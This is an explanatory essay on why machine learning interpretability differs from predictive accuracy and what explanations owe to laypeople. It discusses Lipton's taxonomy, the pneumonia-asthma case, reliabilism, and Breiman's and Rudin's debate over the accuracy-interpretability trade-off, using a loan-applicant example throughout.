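# Why interpretability differs from predictive accuracy, and what explanations owe to non-experts

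## What do interpretability, explanation and accuracy mean?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how or why a model produces its outputs. Predictive accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match the known answers on data outside its training set. *Importance of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, describes the difference as one between knowing what a model predicts and knowing why. Researchers who work on the "why" call their field explainable AI. Knowing why matters most when a model's output helps decide what happens to someone, such as whether a lender grants credit or a court releases a defendant.

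### Training a model and scoring it

Most models of this sort come from supervised learning, which uses past cases with known outcomes. A lender might collect old loans, each with some facts about the borrower and a record of whether the money came back. The model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the facts *x* about one person and returns a score *f(x)*, such as an estimated probability of repayment. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the parameters by comparing the scores with the recorded outcomes and adjusting the parameters to reduce the total error. The lender then picks a threshold *t* and lends only to applicants who score *t* or more.

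*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of what this looks like to a loan applicant. A bank's model uses each person's age, income and current account balance. A 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account applies for a loan, and the automated system refuses her. She sees neither *f* nor *t*, but the bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before she applies again.

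To test such a model, developers hold back a random part of the old cases during training, because a model that had memorised its training cases would look excellent if tested on them. Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of held-out cases the model gets right. This figure can be misleading. If 900 of 1,000 held-out borrowers repaid, a model that approves everybody is 90% accurate but has learned nothing. The lecture notes *Measuring and Validating Classification Model Quality* warn about such unbalanced data, and add that accuracy gives every case equal weight, though some may matter more than others. A common alternative, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a borrower who repaid, above a randomly chosen negative one. Google's *Classification* gives the AUC as 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect model.

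Anyone who has a model's predictions and the true outcomes can compute both measures without examining how the model works.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two broad ways to understand why a model produces an output. Transparency concerns how the model works, while a post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method produces afterward. The opposite of a transparent model is a black box, whose workings are too complex or too secret for people to follow.

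Transparency can mean several things. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters to its output. Lipton calls this simulatability. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks human limits leave less room for dispute than one might expect.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is the balance below $5,000? is the income above $40,000?) that ends in an output. A tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, but each applicant answers only twenty questions. The refused applicant could check her own route by hand without knowing how the bank treats everyone else. Lipton therefore distinguishes two versions of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed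 for a single output.

Decomposability, a different property, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning that a person can grasp separately. An input such as "account balance" meets this requirement, but an anonymous input labelled V17 does not, and neither does a ratio that an engineer assembled from six other quantities. Even when the inputs are easy to understand, their weights in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, are not a reliable measure of their importance. In Lipton's example, the weight of flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

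Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep neural networks had no comparable guarantee when Lipton wrote. This kind of transparency is somewhat useful to an engineer who retrains a model every month, but probably not to a loan applicant.

These distinctions support Lipton's conclusion that no family of models is interpretable by nature, despite the popular belief that linear models and trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton also concludes that a deep tree or a very large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A neural network is made of layers of weighted sums, with a simple curve applied to each sum. One with three inputs, four intermediate units and one output needs sixteen multiplications, which the applicant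 could do with a pencil and a calculator. A linear model with 5,000 inputs needs 5,000 multiplications, and nobody can hold the whole model in mind, even though its form is simple.

Even if the network passes the pencil test, its four intermediate units may not correspond to anything that has a name. The applicant could then reproduce her score exactly without learning the reason for it. The network would be simulatable but not decomposable. Linear models can lose decomposability too, because they often need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well as a deep network does from nearly raw data. A small linear model with plain inputs has neither problem. Lipton's example is the credit-scoring company FICO, which chose a type of linear model partly for its interpretability and gave it inputs such as debt ratio and the number of late payments.

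Post-hoc explanation appeals to developers because they can keep an opaque model, along with its predictive performance, and still offer some account of what it does. Lipton compares this with the way people explain themselves, since they may reach a decision by one process and later justify it by another. Such justifications can mislead. College admissions officers have attributed decisions to virtues like "leadership" when the attribution concealed racial or gender discrimination, and a method tuned to produce satisfying explanations could do the same on a larger scale. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it as necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient, since an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to help anyone.

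Transparent models and post-hoc explanation are less distinct than their names suggest. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for unifying explanation methods, points out that even a transparent model needs someone to communicate the relevant result, and that post-hoc methods can be useful even when the model's internals are visible.

### Kinds of explanation, and who wants them

Four kinds of explanation come up again and again. Here is how each might look in the loan case (the figures other than the $14,000 are invented):

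- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. "Your balance took 30 points off your score, your age took off 2, and your income added 12." SHAP, which borrows its method of sharing out credit from game theory, is one of the most widely used techniques.
- A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have to differ for the decision to change. "If your account had held $14,000, the bank would have approved the loan."
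- An explanation by example points to similar cases. "Of the ten past borrowers most like you, six failed to repay."
- A prose explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences, which a person, a template or a language model may write. "The bank refused your application because you have little in your account to fall back on."

The categories overlap. The bank's message to the applicant, for example, was a counterfactual written in prose. All four sentences are also what *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) calls local, because they concern one decision. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, and an applicant who suspects that the bank turns down everyone from her neighbourhood would need something of that sort.

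Which explanation is any use depends on who is asking.

| Audience | In the loan case | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The team that built the model | Where does the model go wrong, and what should we change? |
| Professional user | A loan officer who sees the score | Should I rely on this score for this applicant? |
| Auditor | An inspector from inside or outside the bank | Is the system as a whole sound and lawful? |
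| Decision subject | The refused applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do about it? |

The decision subject, the person the decision is about, is usually a layperson, meaning someone with no training in machine learning, whatever else they know. Other lists of audiences are longer. The technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) has separate entries for data providers, system integrators and policymakers, and calls the decision subject the "AI subject". *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts developers, who may use findings about a model's internal mechanisms to redesign it, with clinicians, who need reasons in terms of the patient's features to justify a diagnosis, and policymakers, who rely on summaries of fairness or compliance across the system.

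The audience in the last row of the table seems hard to serve in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about 71% of whom had used feature attribution. Of the 34, 44.1% reported trouble explaining the results to end users. The sample is small. People who found the methods useful may also have been more likely to answer, so the survey is more likely to understate the trouble than overstate it.

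### A term without an agreed definition

Lipton observed in 2016 that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined, and the literature suggested the latter. Ten years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues report that there is still no consensus on what an explanation is. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve, and 11% included a study with users, though the last two groups may overlap. These figures are rough, because the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and a 12% error rate is about as large as the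 11% figures themselves. Only a much larger error would change the general finding that most papers propose methods and few formally define their goals.

Regulators also define explainability differently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares several official definitions. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, asks in its principles for easily understood information that enables the people affected to understand how the system arrived at the outcome. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank that gave the applicant a complete printout of its formula could plausibly satisfy the American definition, but it would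 fail the OECD's unless she could understand the formula.

Garouani and colleagues use "explainability" for after-the-fact accounts of a black box and "interpretability" for models whose mechanisms people can follow from the start, though they acknowledge that other studies treat the words as synonyms. *GFGE* defines interpretability separately for data, for a model and for an explanation. Each definition specifies an observer or recipient whose understanding matters, but none guarantees that the explanation is faithful or helps the recipient.

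*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) builds that observer into the mathematics. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise a model's error. The paper adds the condition that the model must be interpretable for a target entity *h*, which may be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI system. On this account, a claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it names an *h*. A list of premises states what *h* needs, and different premises yield different theories, much as different postulates yield different geometries.

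They work out one case in full, the "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited capacity for reasoning. For this user, a model must meet three conditions, which are easiest to see when *h* is the loan applicant.

The model's concepts must match hers. If she judges one person's income steadier than another's, any measure of "steady income" inside the model must rank the two the same way. The model's output must also depend only on those shared concepts. If two versions of an application, *z* and *z′*, have the same concept values, *c(z)* = *c(z′)*, they must receive the same score, *f(z)* = *f(z′)*. A model whose score changed with the hour she submitted the form would fail this requirement, unless the hour was one of the concepts. Finally, the model must combine the concepts only in ways she can follow. No human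 can use a rule with a thousand conditions, even if it is well defined. A model that fails these requirements for her might meet them for the bank's data scientist, who has a larger vocabulary and more patience for long formulas.

Shared concepts are harder to establish than they may seem. Barbiero and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit from a standard collection, made copies with more and more red in them, and tested whether three models that process both images and text ranked the copies by redness. The models' rankings mostly differed from one another and were often far from the true order. For two of the models, swapping the positions of the same two pictures could change the answer. If models can fail on "red" like this, there is little reason to assume that they share our concepts of "creditworthy" or "stable employment".

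Once the premises are fixed, mathematics or measurement can show whether a model meets them, and Barbiero and colleagues hold that this needs no user study. They do call for user studies to find out which premises suit a real person. For the refused applicant, that is probably where most of the difficulty lies. Somebody has to find out which concepts she has and how long a rule she can follow, and treating her as a user with a fixed vocabulary and a definite limit on computation is a considerable idealisation. Barbiero and colleagues also leave open whether their three premises cover everything that interpretability involves.

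## Why is an accurate model not thereby an understood one?

An analyst can measure a model's accuracy without examining how the model works, so accuracy cannot distinguish two models that make the same predictions in different ways. This is not necessarily a problem, since most people cannot say how a bathroom scale works and are content to read the number. Anyone who thinks accuracy is not enough has to show that people want things from a model that accuracy does not measure, and that understanding the model would help them get those things.

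### What the score leaves out

Lipton argues that people would not ask for interpretations if accuracy and similar metrics covered everything they cared about. The demand therefore suggests a mismatch between good performance on held-out cases, which supervised learning aims for, and a model's effects in use. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to pick productive people while staying ethical and legal. Developers can train a model on some measure of productivity, but they have no comparable measure of ethics, so neither training nor testing accounts for it.

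A mismatch can also arise after training, when people respond to the model. Lipton gives the example of credit scores. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by periodically requesting a higher credit limit while spending no more than before. This raises her score without changing her ability to repay. If enough borrowers do this, the score will predict repayment less well than it did on the old data.

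This argument has a weakness, because people can want things for poor reasons. Lipton allows that someone might feel more at ease with a model she understands, even if the understanding served no purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain more specifically when the demand for interpretability is justified. They trace it to incompleteness, which means that the problem as the developers wrote it down leaves out something people want from the system. The training algorithm cannot optimize for the missing part, and the usual tests cannot measure it.

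Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location from several sensors may be quite uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Similarly, a lender that knows that about 10% of its borrowers will default, but not which ones, can allow for this in the interest rate. An example of incompleteness is a lending model that marks down people who have recently moved to the country, because their records are short, when nobody at the bank has thought of this. The lender has no estimate of the effect and doesn't know that it needs one.

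Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind. Scientists cannot fully state in advance what would count as knowledge, so they ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so they cannot test them all. A lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to write into a program. Developers may train a system on a stand-in for the real goal, as when they design a clinical system to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients are likely to stick to the treatment. Finally, two goals such as privacy and accurate prediction may compete, and nobody may know exactly how much improving one would worsen the other. This last situation fits least well because, if both goals are measurable, experiments could in principle map the trade-off, which makes it look more like uncertainty.

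They claim only that an explanation is one way to make the gaps visible. It does not fill them, so if the bank learns that its model deducts points for a recent change of address, somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose the bank is choosing between two models and tests both on the same 1,000 past applicants. Each gets 100 of them wrong, so each is 90% accurate. If the models have no errors in common, they give opposite answers for 200 applicants.

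The general rule is simple. When the only answers are yes and no, two models disagree about a person exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. Let each model have an error rate *e*, and let *b* be the share of all cases that both get wrong. Then A alone is wrong in a share *e* − *b* of cases, and so is B alone, which makes the rate of disagreement

*d* = 2(*e* − *b*).

The disagreement rate is zero if the models make all the same mistakes, and reaches its maximum of 2*e* if they share none (provided *e* is no more than a half). If the errors were independent, the models in the example would share about 10 mistakes and disagree about 180 people. Models trained on the same records will probably share more mistakes than that.

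So for as many as 200 people in 1,000, the bank's choice between two equally accurate models determines whether they get a loan. The existence of many equally accurate models is also relevant to whether an understandable model has to predict less well. Lipton notes that, when deciding whether to trust a model, people may care about which cases it gets right as well as how many. If a model errs only where humans also err, handing control to it isn't expected to make outcomes worse. If it errs on cases that people find easy, keeping a person to supervise it may always have some advantage.

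So far, nobody has needed to understand either model, because an analyst could find the 200 people by comparing the two lists of predictions. The case is harder when the lists are identical.

Suppose all the bank's past borrowers come from one town with a few large employers, where the people with a regular monthly wage are exactly the people with a full-time contract. Model A approves people with a regular wage, and model B approves people with a full-time contract. The two agree on every applicant in the test, and both are 90% accurate. The bank then opens a branch in a city where many people earn a regular wage from several part-time jobs. Suppose also that repayment depends on the wage rather than the contract, and that 90% of people with a regular wage repay, compared with 10% of people without one. For 1,000 applicants in the city, the results might look like this.

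| Applicants in the city | Number | Would repay | Mistakes by A | Mistakes by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular wage, full-time contract | 400 | 360 | 40 | 40 |
| Regular wage, no full-time contract | 300 | 270 | 30 | 270 |
| Neither | 300 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 100 | 340 |

Model A is still 90% accurate, while B has dropped to 66%. If repayment had depended on the contract instead, the two columns of mistakes would be swapped. The bank cannot tell from the town's records which of these is true, because they include nobody who has a regular wage without a contract. A bigger sample from the same town would not help. Knowing that B relies on contracts gives the bank a reason to check, before it opens the branch, whether people with several part-time jobs repay their loans, though it does not prove that B is the worse model.

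Real models do this. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, retell a well-known story about a model that perfectly separated pictures of huskies from pictures of wolves. An explanation method showed that it was relying on snow in the background. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a more serious case. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the models relied on text printed on the images, the edges of the images or the position of the patients' shoulders. Those clues would disappear at a hospital that labelled images and positioned patients differently.

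### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example in this literature, which comes from a large medical project of the mid-1990s. The project's researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

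The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the best network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. On another, the gap was only about 0.02. Caruana later recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that high accuracy on the test set was not enough to give the team confidence in the network, because of something that turned up in a different model.

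The team was also training a system that produced written rules, which was less accurate than the network but had output people could read. It produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. This seems odd even without medical training, and the researchers raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate below that of other patients. In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

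The rule was accurate on the held-out records because they came from the same hospitals as the training records, and those hospitals treated asthmatics the same way in both. The records showed how often asthmatics died when they received intensive care. But to decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to know how often asthmatics would die if it sent them home, and hardly any record could show that.

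Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and that 25% would die without it. In the data that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed, about 11% of all patients died. A model that puts an asthmatic's risk at 5% will pass every test on past patients. But if the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, the asthmatics will lose the care that kept their death rate at 5%, and a quarter of them will die. As Lipton observes, using the model in this way would make its predictions false.

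Nobody saw the asthma pattern inside the neural network. The team inferred, reasonably, that the network must have learned it because the rule-based system had learned it from the data. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from its inputs, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially intensive treatment, which could have led the network to learn that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single negative weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

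Work two decades later suggests that the original researchers were right to worry about other patterns. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, training a new model on 9,847 records and testing it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, along with a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a person can examine each part by itself. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more intensive care, though they had not confirmed it. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered all the normal rates as zero.

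However, a readable model does not explain the disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves reflect correlations, and that adding or removing inputs would change some of them. In one curve, the risk jumps at about age 67, which may reflect retirement or a change of insurance, or may be partly an accident of the data. Similarly, the asthma rule only raised a question, which was answered by doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

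### Would better testing be enough?

Lipton concedes that if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. Lipton also thinks that richer performance measures could narrow the gap between test scores and real goals. For instance, a bank that worries more about wrongful refusals than about bad loans could count each wrongful refusal as three mistakes.

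Some philosophers go further and hold that careful testing can justify relying on a model that nobody understands, a position known as reliabilism. Alex John London's version, as Grote describes it, draws on medicine, where doctors only partly understand how some powerful treatments work, and explanations based on incomplete theory often mislead. London therefore wants hospitals to judge a model as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to receive the new treatment or not. Grote credits London with insisting that the evaluation should look at patients' health as well as diagnostic accuracy. This answers part of Lipton's complaint about mismatch.

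Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, likewise argue that black boxes raise fewer problems for knowledge than many scholars believe. On their account, a doctor may believe a system's output if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results. Evidence of this reliability can come from validation, checks that the results hold up when conditions vary, the system's record in use, and expert knowledge. They do not claim that reliability also settles the ethical questions. In *Response to our reviewers*, they discuss the concern that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

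A reliabilist can also argue that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which was the question its data could be used to answer. On this reading, the mistake would have been to use the model for a different question. Hospital staff would need to know where their data came from and to test the model on the decision they mean to make, and they could do both without looking inside it.

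This describes the error well but seems less convincing as a way of catching it. The doctors on the project already knew that asthmatics with pneumonia get urgent care, but by Caruana's account, no one connected this with the model until they saw the strange rule. Caruana writes in his slides that most data has "unexpected landmines" and is much too difficult to understand fully. A randomised trial might well have exposed the problem too, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatics home.

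Grote's main objection is that results for models generalise less well than results for drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, its results are supposed to hold elsewhere, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently or use another camera. One model for detecting a diabetic eye disease surpassed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Grote acknowledges that philosophers dispute how far drug trials generalise, so the difference is probably one of degree. Grote also finds Durán and Jongsma's conditions too vague, since a model that is slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable. Yet Grote thinks transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places, although it helps developers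 see what might go wrong.

Astronomy offers a more favourable case for reliabilism. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Its data are so sparse that many different images would fit them, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. The astronomers ran several imaging methods on the same data. They trusted the ring, which generally appeared across methods, and discounted bright spots whose positions varied between methods. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could add an opaque machine learning method on the same terms. They see little need to make it interpretable as long as other methods provide independent checks on its results.

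They warn that a network trained on simulations inherits the simulations' faults. No single simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy has matched all eleven observations that the astronomers tested it against. They also note that mistakes in astronomy rarely harm anyone. But they see good reasons to prefer interpretable models when American courts use algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, partly because a person may have a right to know why she received a particular decision.

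Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends opaque systems in science more generally. Peters argues that full transparency is too high a standard because reasoning from evidence can always go wrong, and scientists accept some uncertainty about their conclusions even when no machine is involved. That is true, but it concerns the amount of uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept it and still object that nobody has written down everything a lender or a hospital wants.

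The dispute has sharpened in medicine because lives depend on accurate diagnosis. Some reliabilists suggest that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to take interpretability seriously. An accurate model cannot help patients if doctors ignore it. The charge also assumes that the interpretable model is less accurate, which is disputed.

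Yoon and colleagues raise a different objection, about blame. They imagine two doctors who each follow a well-validated model that wrongly sends a patient home. One doctor could see that the model's reasoning was faulty and the other could not. They argue that the first doctor is more to blame, so interpretability affects who is accountable even when the validation is identical. This is persuasive about blame, but it does not show that patients fare better with interpretable models. Making a model readable may mainly shift responsibility from the company that built it to the doctor who used it. Yoon and colleagues notice this themselves, citing a 2016 US provision that exempts much medical decision software from the testing required of medical devices, provided that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

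In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan doubts that there is a distinct black box problem to solve. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature provides it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. On this view, those who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. Yoon and colleagues mention a case that gives Krishnan some support, in which a team analysed a large, detailed dataset and found a serious bias against Black Americans in a healthcare algorithm whose workings it could not see. They add that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work appreciably easier.

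Much of this is compatible with what defenders of interpretability say. Lipton also thinks that a claim about interpretability means little until someone defines the term, and Doshi-Velez and Kim treat interpretability as a way to check on other goals. Krishnan and the defenders disagree mainly about how many of those goals people can name in advance. An auditor has to decide what to look for, so the pneumonia team could have checked the network's predictions for asthmatics or pregnant women only if somebody had thought to. With the list of rules, the team noticed asthma without looking for it. Krishnan's advice seems sound when people can list their concerns, but weaker when they can't.

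### Understanding as an aim of its own

Some people may also want to understand a model for its own sake, or at least want something that testing could not replace. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, notes that philosophers long regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation and recognised it only more recently as an achievement in its own right. Many now count it among the central goals of science.

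According to Räz, a person understands a model to the extent that she grasps the function it computes, and feeling that she understands it is not enough. She might show her grasp by saying how the output would change if an input changed, or by predicting roughly what the model will do without calculating it. Other people must also be able to learn and check what she has grasped.

Neither accuracy nor understanding guarantees the other. Anyone can understand a model that approves every applicant, however badly it predicts. A large network may predict very well even though nobody can say what it would predict if an applicant changed jobs.

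Räz separates understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. The refused applicant wants to understand the bank's model because it produced her refusal. An economist might hope to use the same model to understand why people fall behind on loans. Philosophers disagree about how well the economist must understand the model itself to do that. Emily Sullivan, whose view Doboszewski and Elder summarise, holds that the obstacle to learning about the world through a model is "link uncertainty" (a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent), not the model's complexity or opacity. Räz and Claus Beisbart have challenged her claim that people already understand these models well enough to learn from them in this way.

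Even on Sullivan's more permissive view, understanding requires both a high test score and evidence about why the inputs bear on the outcome, which usually comes from outside the model. Doboszewski and Elder give an example from Meskhidze's work on cosmology, where researchers use machine learning alongside simulations that contain the relevant physics. The learned models add to understanding there because they rest on models that scientists already understood.

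*Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc and Germain, 2024) takes up Krishnan's distinction between two things someone may want when she asks "why?" about a model. She may want a justification for the way it decides. For example, it makes sense for a model of house prices to consider the age of the roof, since the buyer of a house with an old roof will soon have to pay for a new one. Or she may want to know how the model's form, data and training made it what it is. A model could have a complete causal history and no good justification, as the husky and wolf classifier does.

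Savulescu, Babic and Cohen draw a similar line between motivating reasons, which actually move an agent to act, and normative reasons, which justify the action. They argue that an effective explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that post-hoc methods are meant to do this but supply normative ones at most. The low balance cited in the bank's message may be a good ground for refusing the applicant a loan, but if her score fell because of her age, the message justifies the refusal without identifying its cause. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue instead that understanding why a decision is correct serves people best, and that it does more for fairness and trust than transparency does. The applicant could reasonably want to know both what caused the refusal and whether it was justified, and she can't learn either from the model's accuracy score.

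Professionals have a more practical reason to understand a model. Lipton compares a model that gives only a prediction to an academic adviser who, when a student asks where to submit a paper, only names a conference. The advice may be excellent, but the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. A loan officer who sees only a score has the same difficulty if she has information about the applicant that the model lacks.

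### When nobody needs an explanation

Many automated systems work well without explanations. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, explanations are unnecessary when either a bad result has no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem so well and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are systems that choose advertisements, sort mail by postal code or prevent aircraft from colliding.

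High stakes do not by themselves create a need for explanation. Many lives depend on collision avoidance systems, for example, but everyone agrees on what counts as failure, and engineers can test for it. Advertising is a less clear example, because it hardly matters who sees an advertisement for shoes, but it may matter a good deal who sees one for a job or a flat.

The black hole case suggests another condition, that independent methods can check the result. A doctor who weighs a model's output against an examination and a blood test may be in a similar position. Blackman, reviewing the arguments for and against explainability in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but does not think it extends to every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

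A model that decides on loans without human review falls short on all of these conditions. A refusal can matter a great deal to the applicant. The bank can count defaults, but it has no complete list of what else it owes applicants, and it rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. If a mail-sorting machine misreads a postal code, somebody notices when the letter arrives in the wrong town. But a wrongful loan refusal leaves no trace of the mistake in the bank's records, and the applicant may be the only person with a reason to look for it.

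## Must an understandable model predict less well?

Accuracy and interpretability are different properties, but that does not mean that more of one requires less of the other. A car's colour and top speed are also different properties, and painting a car red does not make it slower. The claim that understandable models predict less well, usually called the accuracy-interpretability trade-off, therefore needs its own evidence.

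A small piece of mathematics favours the trade-off. Transparent models are a subset *S* of the set *F* of all models. If *L(f)* is the error of model *f* across everyone it might ever assess, then the lowest error in the subset cannot be below the lowest error overall:

min *L(f)* over *S* ≥ min *L(f)* over *F*.

But the two sides may be equal. The inequality also applies to the best models that could exist, whereas a bank has to use the model its training algorithm found using a limited number of old loans. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in those records, and a simpler one may then predict better for new applicants.

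In *Shaking up the dogma*, a philosophical paper on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that the trade-off exists. They think one would be hard to find because accuracy is narrowly defined, while interpretability depends on the context. We therefore have to rely largely on experience with real data to judge whether the trade-off exists.

### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's reply

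In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman famously argued that there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, retells his argument and disputes part of it. Breiman described two cultures in statistics. Data modellers assumed a fairly simple equation for how their data arose, and drew conclusions from its weights. Algorithmic modellers aimed to predict well, without claiming to describe the process behind the data. Breiman favoured the algorithmic culture, and complained that data modellers published findings without checking whether their equations fitted the data.

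Leo Breiman thought that accurate prediction generally required complicated methods, a conflict he called the Occam dilemma. His own work seemed to support this. He had helped to develop decision trees with a 1984 method called CART, and he gave them an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His later method, the random forest, predicts better by combining many trees, but he accepted that no doctor could interpret "fifty trees hooked together".

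Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied that he had not met this dilemma in his work. On one dataset, all the models he fitted with between 27 and 36 borrower characteristics did equally well on the test sample. He then tried many small adjustments for particular groups of borrowers, but none improved on his single scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm.

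Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. According to Rudin, Breiman probably had in mind linear models and CART trees. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree overall, so it can miss a more accurate tree that is just as easy to read. Computers can now search far more thoroughly. A linear model has a different limitation, since it must add the same amount to the score for every extra year of age. A generalised additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, replaces each straight line with a curve:

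*f(x)* = *a* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ).

Such a model can let risk fall with age and then level off. Breiman's B for prediction may therefore have been fair for CART but too low for readable models in general.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Breiman himself supplied the idea that Rudin uses against him. He had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin *θ* of the best model *f*\*:

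{ *f* in *F* : *L(f)* ≤ *L(f*\**)* + *θ* }.

If the best lending model misclassifies 10% of applicants and *θ* is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 11% or fewer.

Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They treat models as points in a space, where models with similar outputs lie close together. A large set may contain a ball, meaning one good model and all its near neighbours. Simple models tend to be spread throughout the space, because a smoother curve can usually follow a wiggly one fairly closely. If the ball is big enough, it will include a simple model that, like every other model in the ball, is accurate to within *θ*.

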